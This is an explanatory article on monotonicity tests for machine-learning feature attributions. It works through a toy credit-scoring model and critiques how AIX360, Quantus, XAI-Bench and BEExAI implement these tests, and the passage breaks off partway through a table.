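# Monotonicity tests for feature attribution

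## What feature attributions claim and what monotonicity tests ask

A feature attribution is a list of numbers showing how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to a single prediction. These inputs, called features, might be the pixels of an image, the words of a review, or the fields of a loan application. Developers use attributions to debug models, and a bank or hospital may use them to explain a decision. A monotonicity test checks the list against the model. The tester adds features one at a time, removes them, or raises their values, and checks whether the output (or the attribution itself) changes the way the list implies. Several tests share this name but measure different things.

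### A credit score with three inputs

Take a lender that scores applicants on yearly income in thousands of dollars, years of credit history and the number of recently missed payments:

score = 300 + 2 × income + 10 × history − 40 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 60, a history of 8 years and 2 missed payments gets 300 + 120 + 80 − 80 = 420. The average applicant, with an income of 50, 5 years of history and 1 missed payment, gets 410. An obvious way to explain the ten-point gap is to multiply each weight by the applicant's difference from the average. That gives income +20, history +30 and missed payments −40, which add up to 10.

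The average applicant serves here as the baseline, the set of values that stand for "feature absent". The baseline is necessary because the formula needs a number for every feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces this need to the way people assign blame, by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. It suggests a black image as the baseline for image models, and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text models. A different baseline gives a different attribution. Against an applicant with zeros in all three fields, who would score 300, the same person's attributions are +120, +80 and −80. These correctly explain the difference between 420 and 300, just as the attributions against the average applicant correctly explain the difference between 420 and 410.

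These are signed attributions. The sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output, and the absolute value shows by how much. Ranking the features from lowest to highest puts missed payments (−40) first if the ranking uses signed values, but last if it uses absolute values. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that a feature with a large attribution is relevant whatever the sign, so a ranking by relevance should use absolute values.

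### How the main methods get their numbers

The formula for a weighted sum shows how much each feature contributes. A neural network has no such weight for each feature, so an attribution method is a procedure for computing comparable numbers.

Gradient saliency replaces the weights with gradients. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that even a highly non-linear image classifier is roughly linear near a given image, so the gradient there can serve as the weights. Their saliency map gives each pixel the absolute value of its gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, or the largest absolute value if the pixel has several colour channels. For the lender's rule, the saliency values are 2, 10 and 40 points per unit of the respective features.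 These values have no sign or baseline and are the same for every applicant.

Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It carries over a habit from linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners debug those models' predictions by inspecting the products of coefficients and feature values. The applicant's attributions are +120, +80 and −80, the same as with the baseline of zeros. This agreement depends on the rule being linear. For other models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the method as a crude, one-step approximation to integrated gradients, which samples the gradient at many points.

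LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its gradients. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) switch off random subsets of the features, run the model on each altered input, and fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. The linear model's weights are the attribution. In their example, a model predicts flu, and LIME gives positive weights to sneezing and headache and a negative weight to the absence of fatigue. They also cap the number of features to keep the explanation short. LIME would recover +20, +30 and −40 for the applicant if it had no cap and switched features off by setting them to their averages, since the rule it approximates is already linear.

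Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players, and they earn their keep when features interact. Suppose the lender adds a joint term, (income − 50) × (history − 5). For this applicant it is worth 10 × 3 = 30 points and lifts the score to 450. To divide the credit, start from the average applicant and switch the features to their real values one by one. The change in output at each switch is that feature's increment. If income goes in before history, its increment is 20, because history still stands at 5 and the joint term is zero. If income goes in after history, its increment is 50. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so income's Shapley value is 35. The same averaging gives history 45 and missed payments −40, and the three add up to the 40 points between 410 and 450. In general, for n features, with v(S) as the output when only the features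 in the set S are present:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the increment.

The formula doesn't specify the model's output when a feature is missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines it for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as the expected output given the features that are present. If high earners tend to have long credit histories, fixing income at 60 also shifts the expected history. When the features are independent and the model is linear, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the mean, which is how the applicant got +20, +30 and −40. Baseline Shapley, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan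 and Najmi, 2020) distinguishes from SHAP, gives absent features fixed baseline values, as in the calculation with the joint term. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of features, which means 8 sets for the lender and over a million for a model with 20 inputs, so in practice software works from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a LIME-style regression yields the Shapley values exactly if it covers all the sets and weights them in a particular way.

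Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and sums each feature's gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline because the gradient at the end point can miss a feature that mattered. If the lender stopped rewarding income above 55, the gradient at 60 would be zero, even though the increase from 50 to 55 had earned the applicant ten points. Under the rule with the joint term, the gradient for income rises evenly from 2 at the baseline to 5 at the applicant's real values. Its average, 3.5, times the income difference of 10 gives 35, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods can also differ. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model outputs the smaller of its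 two inputs, which change from (0, 0) at the baseline to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole change in output, while Shapley values credit each input with half.

### Why there is no answer key

The usual standard for an attribution is faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model computes rather than what people find plausible. For example, a loan officer may expect income to affect a loan model's score the most. If missed payments affect it more, an attribution that ranks income first is plausible but unfaithful.

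For a weighted sum with a fixed baseline, arithmetic can show whether an attribution is faithful. For a large network, Cai and colleagues describe a paradox in which judging an attribution requires precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, but people want attributions because they lack that knowledge. Asking experts to grade the explanations does not help, because they cannot see inside the model either.

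Even complete knowledge of the model would not settle every attribution. We know the lender's joint term, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 30 points between income and history. An even split is reasonable, but it is a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss an example that takes the smaller of two inputs, and write that preferring one attribution to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

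Sarpong and Commey describe one exception, a protocol in which researchers plant a telltale word in the training texts, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then see whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. Without such a setup, a tester can check the attribution only against the model's behavior, by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the result with what the attribution implied. The alternative is to prove from the method's definition that its attributions always meet a stated requirement, called an axiom.

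### The questions that share a name

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, reviewed the formulas that researchers use to grade explanations. They found that papers use the same term for different quantities and also give a single quantity several names. Monotonicity is an example. A second applicant, with the same income of 60 and history of 8 years but no missed payments, makes the differences easier to see. Under the lender's original rule, this person scores 500, and the attributions against the average applicant are +20 for income, +30 for history and +40 for missed payments.

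One monotonicity test starts at the baseline, switches the features to their real values from least to most important, and checks whether the output ever falls. Here the output rises from 410 to 430, 460 and 500, so the attribution passes. IBM's toolkit AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) includes this test, which reports only pass or fail.

The growing-increments test is stricter. It counts how often an added feature changes the output at least as much as the one before, on the reasoning that this should happen if the ranking is right. The second applicant's increments are 20, 30 and 40. If a faulty method had ranked the same three features in reverse, the output would go from 410 to 450, 480 and 500. It would still never fall, but the increments would shrink at every step.

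Other tests remove one feature at a time and compare the resulting change in the prediction with the attributions. In the version that Subhash and colleagues credit to Nguyen and Martínez, the tester replaces one feature's value with random draws, leaves the others at their real values, and records how far the prediction moves on average. The tester repeats this for every feature, then computes the monotonicity correlation, which is the rank correlation between these average changes and the absolute attributions. A value of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Subhash and colleagues also list similar tests that reset the feature to a baseline instead of drawing random values, or that keep one feature and reset the rest.

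The remaining questions compare one attribution with another. If the second applicant's income rose from 60 to 70, its attribution would rise from 20 to 40. This is consistent with what Sundararajan and Najmi call demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, that feature's attribution should not fall either. The model can also change. If the lender raised the weight on income from 2 to 3, the attribution for an income of 60 would rise from 20 to 30. Lundberg and Lee's consistency requirement is that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the feature's attribution should not fall. Subhash and colleagues classify this as "monotonic-consistency". Both requirements apply to a method across many inputs or models, so it is possible to prove that a method satisfies them, whereas tests that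 add or remove features evaluate one attribution for one prediction.

### Monotonic models

A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with the other features fixed at any values, never lowers the output. This is a property of the model and doesn't depend on any attribution. The lender's original rule is monotonic in income and in history. Adding the joint term makes it no longer monotonic in income, because for someone with one year of history, each extra thousand dollars adds 2 points directly but subtracts 4 through the joint term.

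Whether a model is monotonic does not determine the result of a test that adds features. Adding a feature changes it from its baseline value to its real value, which may be lower. For an applicant with an income of 40, adding income lowers it from 50, and the original rule's output drops by 20 points, as it should in a model that is monotonic in income. The rule with the joint term is not monotonic in income, yet its output for the second applicant rises at every step, from 410 to 430, 470 and 530, as income, missed payments and history are added in order of rank. Demand monotonicity connects the two ideas, since it applies only to features in which the model is monotonic.

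## Adding features from least to most important: the pass-or-fail test

The pass-or-fail test needs a trained classifier, one input, an attribution for that input and a baseline. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on the real input and note the class it predicts. The test follows the probability of this class throughout, even if the model prefers another class along the way.
2. Set every feature to its baseline value.
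3. Sort the features by their attributions, lowest first.
4. Restore the first feature to its real value, run the model and record the probability. Keep that feature in place, restore the next one, and continue to the end of the list.
5. Return true if the probability never fell from one step to the next, and false otherwise.

In symbols, p₀ is the probability at the baseline and pₖ is the probability once the first k features have their real values. The attribution passes if pₖ ≥ pₖ₋₁ for every k from 1 to n. The test takes n + 1 runs of the model, compared with 2ⁿ for an exact Shapley calculation. For images, testers usually restore pixels in groups, because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 of them.

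An attribution fails if the probability drops even slightly at any step, so the pass rate depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose each restored feature has a 5 percent chance of lowering the probability, independently of the others. With four features, 81 percent of attributions would pass. With 30 features, 21 percent would pass, and with 224 steps, only about one in a hundred thousand would. Pass rates from datasets with different numbers of features are therefore not comparable.

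### From a correlation to a verdict

IBM's *Metrics* page, the reference for AIX360's evaluation functions, credits the test to *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which first appeared in 2019. But that paper reported a graded score rather than a pass-or-fail result. It introduced CEM-MAF, a method for explaining image classifiers. Part of CEM-MAF's output is a "pertinent positive", a small set of image regions that is enough on its own for the classifier to predict the same class. The researchers cut each image into 200 regions. CEM-MAF gives the regions weights, then adds them from the highest weight down until the classifier returns the original class.

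The CEM-MAF paper compares its method with LIME and Grad-CAM by measuring how each added region changes the classifier's confidence. It ranks the prediction scores recorded after each addition and correlates those ranks with the ranks expected if confidence rose every time. In the paper's convention, a perfect result is −1. Regions were ordered by weight for LIME and by colour for Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap from a network's convolutional layers. The images were celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset and photographs of skin lesions.

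| Images | Method | Regions selected | Selected regions alone give the same class | Correlation (−1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CEM-MAF | 16.0 | 100% | −0.742 |
| Faces | LIME | 75.1 | 30% | 0.035 |
| Faces | Grad-CAM | 17.6 | 30% | 0.266 |
| Skin lesions | CEM-MAF | 66.7 | 100% | −0.976 |
| Skin lesions | LIME | 108.3 | 100% | −0.986 |
| Skin lesions | Grad-CAM | 95.6 | 50% | −0.772 |

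On faces, the classifier's confidence was almost unrelated to the number of LIME regions added, and it tended to fall as Grad-CAM's regions were added. On skin lesions, LIME did slightly better than CEM-MAF. Luss and colleagues conclude that their method is "best or on par", which is a fair reading of the last column. CEM-MAF's 100 percent scores are less impressive than they look, because the method keeps adding regions until the class matches. The correlations also cover sequences of very different lengths, with 16 regions versus 75 on faces.

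The pass-or-fail version comes from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced AIX360. It describes starting from the baseline and restoring "the features that have positive relevance" in increasing order of importance. In their account of the correlation, Luss and colleagues require only that confidence rise with each addition, and they build the pertinent positive itself from most to least important.

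Replacing the correlation with a pass-or-fail result discards a lot of information. If ten features are added and the probability rises steadily except that two neighbouring values are swapped, the rank correlation is −0.988 in Luss and colleagues' convention, which is nearly perfect, but the attribution still fails. Even their best average, −0.986, means that the probability did not rise steadily for some of the images.

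Arya and colleagues expect the probability to rise if the features are "(independent) positively correlated with the decision". This condition concerns the model and its inputs, not whether the attribution ranks the features correctly.

### The iris example

An example notebook for AIX360 applies the test to LIME on the iris dataset, which has four measurements per flower and three species. The model, a random forest of 500 decision trees, classifies 29 of the 30 test flowers correctly. LIME gives each measurement a signed weight, and the baseline value of every measurement is zero.

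The explanation for the first flower passes. It also scores 0.985 out of a possible 1 on the toolkit's other metric, which correlates the weights with the effect of resetting each feature on its own, but a comment under the output calls this second result weak, perhaps because it is left over from an earlier run. Over the whole test set, 25 of 30 explanations pass, a proportion of 0.833. The notebook concludes that LIME's explanations are "fairly good using this measure".

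To support that conclusion, the notebook would also have to shuffle LIME's weights before each test and count how many of the 30 flowers still pass, which it doesn't do. If that count were also about 25, the pass rate would reflect the forest and the baseline (no real iris has petals of length zero) and would not be evidence that LIME's weights are good. A smaller model shows that this is quite possible.

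### Why every order can pass

Consider a model with three inputs whose output is a probability:

f = 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.4c

The output is 0.1 at the baseline (0, 0, 0) and 0.8 at the input (1, 1, 1). Feature a adds 0.1, b adds 0.2 and c adds 0.4, so a correct attribution ranks them a, b, c from least to most important. Restoring them in that order raises the output from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8. This order passes the test, but so does every other order.

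| Order of restoring | Output after each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (correct) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | pass |
| a, c, b | 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | pass |
| b, a, c | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | pass |
| b, c, a | 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | pass |
| c, a, b | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | pass |
| c, b, a (reversed) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | pass |

An attribution that rates c as the least important input passes, although c contributes more than the other two inputs together. Three random numbers would also pass. The increments shrink in the reversed order, as they did for the lender's second applicant, but the test checks only their signs.

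The same thing happens in every additive model, meaning a model that handles each feature separately and adds up the results:

f(x) = c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Write dᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(xᵢ′) for the amount that feature i adds when it moves from its baseline value xᵢ′ to its real value xᵢ. Restoring feature i changes one term of the sum and leaves the others alone. Its increment is therefore dᵢ, whichever features are already in place. Now let an attribution put the features in some order, with π(k) as the feature restored at step k. Then

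pₖ − pₖ₋₁ = d₍π(k)₎

and the attribution passes exactly when this difference is at least zero at every step. Since the steps go through each feature once, the condition is simply that no dᵢ is negative. The order π has dropped out. With all features included and all steps checked, the verdict for an additive model depends on the signs of the true contributions and not on the attribution at all.

All n! orders of the features pass if no feature lowers the output, and all of them fail if even one does, including the order given by the exactly correct attribution.

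The result also holds for two-class logistic regression, which is commonly used for credit scoring. Logistic regression converts an additive score to a probability with a function that always increases, so each step raises or lowers the probability exactly when it raises or lowers the score. In any model, the verdict can depend on the order only if at least one feature lowers the output when some sets of features are in place but not when others are. Interactions between features can cause this, but where they are weak or all act in the same direction, the ranking doesn't affect the verdict.

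Luss and colleagues' correlation has the same weakness when all contributions are positive. In the three-input model, all six orders produce a steady rise and would score a perfect −1.

### When a feature lowers the output

Most real predictions have some features that lower the score. The lender's applicant with an income of 60 and two missed payments is typical. The correct contributions are +20 for income, +30 for history and −40 for missed payments. This correct attribution must fail the test, because restoring missed payments lowers the score by 40 points whenever it is done.

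How a toolkit treats this case depends on three choices. It may restore every feature or only those with positive attributions. It may sort by the signed attribution or by its absolute value. It may compare the first restored feature with the baseline or start comparing at the second. The table below applies the combinations to this applicant and to one with an income of 40, for whom income contributes −20; both attributions are exactly right.

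| Version of the test | Income 60: scores | Result | Income 40: scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, signed order, every step | 410, 370, 390, 420 | fail | 410, 370, 350, 380 | fail |
| All features, order by absolute value, every step | 410, 430, 460, 420 | fail | 410, 390, 420, 380 | fail |
| All features, signed order, first step skipped | 370, 390, 420 | pass | 370, 350, 380 | fail |
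| All features, order by absolute value, first step skipped | 430, 460, 420 | fail | 390, 420, 380 | fail |
| Positively rated features only, every step | 410, 430, 460 | pass | 410, 440 | pass |

The correct attribution passes if the test restores only the features with positive attributions, as Arya and colleagues describe. The result also now depends on the attribution. In an additive model, the test passes exactly when every feature with a positive attribution raises the output or leaves it unchanged. A faulty method that gave missed payments +5 would fail.

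However, the test checks only the features with positive values. An attribution that gives income +500, history −3 and missed payments −1 passes because income does raise the score, even though the attribution has the wrong sign for history and makes missed payments look trivial. An attribution with no positive values passes automatically, since there is nothing to restore. The order of the positive features still doesn't affect the result.

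Skipping the first step has a stranger effect. The lowest-ranked feature goes in unchecked, so it may lower the output without penalty. In an additive model this leads to three cases:

- If no feature lowers the output, every order passes, as before.
- If exactly one feature lowers it, the attribution passes only if it ranks that feature last in importance. A random order would do so one time in n.
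- If two or more features lower it, every order fails.

The attribution therefore affects the result only when exactly one contribution is negative, and then only through which feature is added first. For the applicant with an income of 60, adding missed payments, then history, then income gives 370, 400 and 420. This order passes the test, although history and income are the wrong way round.

The published descriptions of AIX360 do not make clear which version of the test applies. Arya and colleagues limit the test to features with positive relevance. The AIX360 reference page describes adding "each attribute in order of increasing importance", but does not specify whether importance means the signed number or the absolute value, or whether the baseline counts as the first point. The iris notebook passes all four of LIME's weights to the function with their signs intact, so any filtering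 or conversion to absolute values would have to happen inside the function.

A user can narrow this down by running the two applicants through the function with a logistic model that has the same contributions and approves both. If both pass, the function ignores negatively rated features. If the first passes and the second fails, it probably uses a signed order and skips the first step. If both fail, it either checks every step or sorts by absolute value. This takes a few minutes and is worth doing because a correct attribution can pass or fail depending on which of these the function does.

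An explanation can also fail because of features it leaves out. trustML, a separate package, runs AIX360's function on every record in a dataset and reports the share that pass. It requests LIME weights for only five features per record and enters zero for the rest, so in a dataset with 30 features, 25 are tied at zero. If the function restores every feature, as its reference page describes, it also restores these 25, in an order that LIME did not choose. If restoring any of them lowers the probability, the explanation can fail.

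Luss and colleagues' correlation handles negative contributions better, provided the tester adds features from lowest to highest. For the applicant with an income of 60, the scores after each addition rise steadily from 370 to 390 to 420, giving a perfect correlation of −1. Adding the same features from highest to lowest gives scores of 440, 460 and 420, and a correlation of +0.5. The attribution is correct in both cases, so a reported correlation is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the order in which the tester added the features.

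### Twenty passes out of twenty in Quantus

Quantus is a toolkit with more than 30 metrics for evaluating explanations, and its Monotonicity metric is a version of the AIX360 test. According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*, the metric starts from a baseline and then replaces each feature "in a sorted attribution vector". The description includes a warning that the metrics' original authors have not verified Quantus's versions, which may differ from the originals.

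Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* runs the metric on the image classifier ResNet-18, with integrated gradients as the attribution method. The baseline is a black image, and pixels change 224 at a time, which makes 224 steps per image. The tutorial prints twenty results, all of them true.

This is hard to believe as a finding about integrated gradients. The classifier's probability would have to get through more than 4,400 steps on half-restored photographs without falling once. Other metrics in the same notebook give a much less flattering picture. One of them correlates attributions with the drop in probability when pixels turn black, and it is negative for 19 of 20 images. (The notebook loads 17 images but prints 20 scores, so its outputs come from more than one run, and the scores may not match up image by image.)

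A simpler possible explanation is that the metric never puts real pixel values back into the baseline image, as the test requires. The tutorial passes the metric a function for changing pixels, which the Quantus documentation describes as replacing the chosen positions with the baseline value. If the metric applies this function to an image that is already black, nothing changes, so the model receives the same black image 224 times and returns the same probability each time. A constant sequence never falls, so the result would be true for any image and any attribution. The tutorial's output is exactly what this error would produce, but it does not prove that the error occurred.

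A quick check would be to shuffle or reverse the attributions and run the metric again. If every result is still true, the metric gives the user no information about the explanation. The toolkit's own quality control could easily miss this problem. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, the developers rewrote Monotonicity in version 0.6.0 to process many inputs at once, and compared the new outputs with the old ones. Agreement between them shows that the rewrite preserved the old behaviour, including any errors.

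In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) used Quantus to compare 14 metrics, including this one, on 2,000 images from each of two datasets. To interpret a monotonicity score from such a study, readers need to know the toolkit and version, the baseline, the number of pixels per step and whether the attributions kept their signs. The tutorial prints a warning that taking absolute values "may destroy or skew information in the explanation".

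### Insertion curves

An insertion curve starts from the same baseline and restores the same features, but it begins with the most important one. The tester plots the output after each step and measures the area under the curve. With a good ranking, the output rises early, so the area is large.

In the three-input model, the correct ranking restores c, then b, then a, which raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Joining the points with straight lines and scaling the horizontal axis to run from 0 to 1 gives an area under the curve of 0.55. The reversed ranking restores a, then b, then c, which raises the output from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, for an area of 0.35. Both rankings pass the pass-or-fail test, although the insertion curve separates them.

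This holds for additive models in general. A feature restored at step k adds its contribution dᵢ to the rest of the curve, so the area is

p₀ + Σ d₍π(k)₎ × (n − k + ½) / n

with the sum running over the steps k from 1 to n. The multiplier shrinks with every step. To make the total as large as possible, the largest contribution has to go first, the next largest second, and so on. Any ranking that puts a smaller contribution ahead of a larger one loses area.

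The area also works as a measure when some contributions are negative. For the applicant with an income of 60, the correct ranking restores history, income and then missed payments. The score goes from 410 to 440, 460 and 420, and the area is about 438, compared with about 392 for the reversed ranking. The correct ranking's curve falls at the end because missed payments, which lower the score, are restored last. A test that required the curve never to fall would reject this ranking.

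Many papers use the reverse procedure. They start from the real input and remove the most important features first, so a good ranking makes the output drop quickly. Stassin and colleagues call this pixel flipping and note that others call it deletion. A catalogue of explanation metrics from the German research centre DFKI groups Arya and colleagues' test with these removal and insertion methods. All of them change features step by step in an order taken from the attribution, so the grouping makes sense procedurally. But insertion and deletion curves measure how early the output changes, and for an additive model that depends on the ranking.

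Unlike the result of the pass-or-fail test, the area under the insertion curve cannot be judged on its own, because it depends on where the output starts and ends. An area of 0.55 is informative only when compared with the area for another ranking of the same features, on the same model and input. The curve also uses only the order of the attributions. Attributions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for c, b and a produce the same area as 400, 2 and 1, although only the first set matches what the features contribute.

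## Checking whether each added feature matters more than the last

The growing-increments test uses the same model runs as the pass-or-fail test, but it compares the size of each increment with the size of the previous one instead of checking each increment's sign. The score is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the second increment is at least equal in size to the first, so it lies between 0 and 1 whatever the output's starting and final values.

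The test comes from XAI-Bench, a library for comparing attribution methods on artificial data, which Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released. They credit the idea to Luss and colleagues, although that team's rank correlation measured something else, namely whether the output kept rising. With pₖ as the output once the first k features are in place, and δₖ = pₖ − pₖ₋₁ as the increment at step k, the score for n features is

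score = [ 1 / (n − 1) ] × Σ 1( |δₖ| ≤ |δₖ₊₁| )

The sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. Each term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

In the three-input model, where a adds 0.1, b adds 0.2 and c adds 0.4, the correct ranking gives increments of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each increment is larger than the one before, so the score is 1. The reversed ranking gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and scores 0, and the other four orders score 0.5. All six orders passed the pass-or-fail test, so this test detects ranking errors that the other one misses.

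It also handles features that lower the output, which could make a correct attribution fail the pass-or-fail test. For the lender's applicant with two missed payments (+20, +30 and −40), the sizes 20, 30 and 40 score 1 if the tester ranks the features by absolute value. Ranking by signed value would put missed payments first, so the sizes would run 40, 20, 30 and score 0.5.

### Only neighbours count

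The score doesn't measure how far out of place a feature is. In an additive model with six features that contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a bad attribution might restore them in the order 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3, rating the three most important features as the three least important. The contribution falls in only one of the five consecutive pairs (from 6 to 1), so the score is 0.8. A much better attribution swaps only adjacent features and restores them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. The contribution falls in three pairs, so the score is 0.4. The rank correlation with the true order is −0.54 for the bad attribution and 0.83 for the better one.

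Attribution methods often work from samples, and sampling noise is most likely to swap features whose contributions are close, so a method can get the broad order right and still put many pairs of features in the wrong order.

### The printed formula and the code

The formula in the XAI-Bench paper reverses the result of the one above. Liu and colleagues add the most important features first but count the pairs in which the increment grows. In the three-input model, the correct attribution produces increments of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the formula as written scores it 0 and scores the reversed attribution 1. Their text describes the opposite comparison, the share of features whose improvement is greater than the next feature's, which would give the correct attribution a score of 1. Reversing either the order or the inequality would fix the formula.

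The README of the *XAI-Bench* code repository lists monotonicity among the metrics but doesn't give the order in which features are added. The published scores are weak evidence that the code adds the least important feature first. On two simulated datasets, SHAP and LIME scored slightly above random weights, whereas the printed formula would tend to score good rankings below random weights. Running the three-input model through the metric with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would show which order the code uses, since the result would be 1 for one order and 0 for the other.

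*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) used XAI-Bench to test new implementations of LIME and SHAP. It follows the prose definition of monotonicity by sorting the attributions from highest to lowest and counting how often the contribution shrinks from one feature to the next. But it estimates each contribution by removing one feature from the full input, rather than adding features cumulatively, so it is not the same test when the model has feature interactions.

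BEExAI, a library for evaluating attributions on tabular data, has a similar inconsistency with a different outcome. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) repeats the XAI-Bench formula, which adds the most important features first and rewards growth. The comment at the top of the code describes "adding the least important features one by one", but the function restores features from the front of a list that the documentation describes as being in descending order of importance. If the documentation is right, the function adds the most important feature first.

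This does not matter for classifiers, because the code tracks the gap between the current output and the full prediction, and that gap shrinks as the output rises. In the three-input model, the gap is 0.7 at the baseline, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0 as c, b and a are added. The changes are −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. Each is higher than the one before, so counting increases from one change to the next gives the correct attribution a score of 1.

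However, the first entry in the code's list is the baseline output, 0.1, instead of the baseline gap, 0.7. The changes become +0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, so the first pair fails and the correct attribution scores 0.5. The reversed attribution still scores 0, so the correct one still ranks higher, but a perfect explanation can't reach 1 on this model.

BEExAI also differs in averaging the gaps over all the test predictions before comparing the steps, so it scores one average curve for the whole dataset. Suppose one explanation has increments of 0.5 and 0.1, in the right order, and another has 0.1 and 0.3, in the wrong order. Scored separately, they get 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. But their average increments are 0.3 and 0.2, which are in the right order and so get a perfect score.

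The published scores fit this reading of the code. The diamond-price dataset has nine features, which make eight consecutive pairs, and Sithakoul and colleagues averaged over five random seeds. Every score should therefore be a multiple of 1/40, and all nine published scores are. They range from 0.675 to 0.975, far higher than any in the XAI-Bench paper, but each run reduces 1,000 predictions to eight yes-or-no comparisons, so the two libraries' scores are not comparable.

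### Averaging over the absent features

At each step, XAI-Bench holds the present features at their real values and draws values for the absent ones from the data distribution, instead of setting them to a fixed baseline. It then averages the model's output over the draws to get pₖ.

Conditional averaging draws values for the absent features from cases that match the present features. If the tester has restored a high income, the credit histories come from high earners. Independent averaging ignores the present features and draws credit histories from all applicants.

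Following earlier work, Liu and colleagues call the independent version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data". They recommend the independent version for explaining why a model denied someone a loan, and the conditional version for finding which genes drive a drug response. Conditional averaging spreads importance among correlated features, and can credit a feature the model never uses, because knowing that feature's value helps predict the others. Nguyen and Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, leave the same choice open for their monotonicity correlation.

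Conditional averaging is the reason for the artificial data. A real dataset may contain nobody with exactly this applicant's income and history, so a tester can only approximate the average for such people. Liu and colleagues mostly used normally distributed features, for which the conditional distribution has an exact formula. For two features with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the expected value of the first given the second is

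E[x₁ | x₂] = ρ × x₂

The choice can change the score of a correct attribution. Suppose the lender's applicants have normally distributed incomes and credit histories, with standard deviations of 20 thousand dollars and 4 years and a correlation of 0.5. Missed payments are unrelated to both. An income of 60 thousand dollars is half a standard deviation above average, so the expected credit history is a quarter of a standard deviation above average, or 6 years instead of 5. Restoring income now raises the expected score by 30 points, 20 from income itself and 10 from the longer expected history. Restoring the real history of 8 years then adds only 20.

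With independent averaging, adding income, then history, then missed payments gives increments of size 20, 30 and 40, and the score is 1. With conditional averaging, the increments have sizes 30, 20 and 40, and the score is 0.5. Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't raise this score, because they are 17.5 for income, 32.5 for history and −40 for missed payments, which puts the features in the same order.

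### What a random ranking scores

A score of 0.55 means little without the expected score for random attributions. For an additive model with a fixed baseline or independent averaging, that expected score is one half for any number of features, provided all the contributions differ in size. In a random order, either of two adjacent features is equally likely to come first, and the second contribution is larger in exactly one of the two orders. Each adjacent pair therefore has a one-half chance of counting toward the score.

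Ties raise this, because the formula counts equal increments as a success. If q is the probability that two randomly chosen features have contributions of the same size, the expected score is

(1 − q) × ½ + q × 1 = (1 + q) / 2

Ties are common in models that ignore many of their inputs. Suppose a loan model has 30 features and uses only five, all with different effects. With a fixed baseline, the other 25 have increments of exactly zero. The chance q that two adjacent features tie in a random ranking is then (25 × 24) / (30 × 29), or 0.69, and a random ranking scores 0.84 on average. Even a ranking that puts the five useful features ahead of all the others, and in the wrong order, gets 24 of its 29 adjacent pairs right and scores 0.83.

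Interactions and correlations also change the chance level, because the increments for the same two features can then grow in both orders or in neither. The table gives the sizes of the increments in all six orders for the applicant with two missed payments. The last column uses the lender's rule with the joint term for income and history.

| Order of restoring | Original rule, independent averaging | Original rule, conditional averaging | Rule with joint term, independent averaging |
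|---|---|---|---|
| income, history, missed | 20, 30, 40: score 1 | 30, 20, 40: score 0.5 | 20, 60, 40: score 0.5 |
| income, missed, history | 20, 40, 30: score 0.5 | 30, 40, 20: score 0.5 | 20, 40, 60: score 1 |
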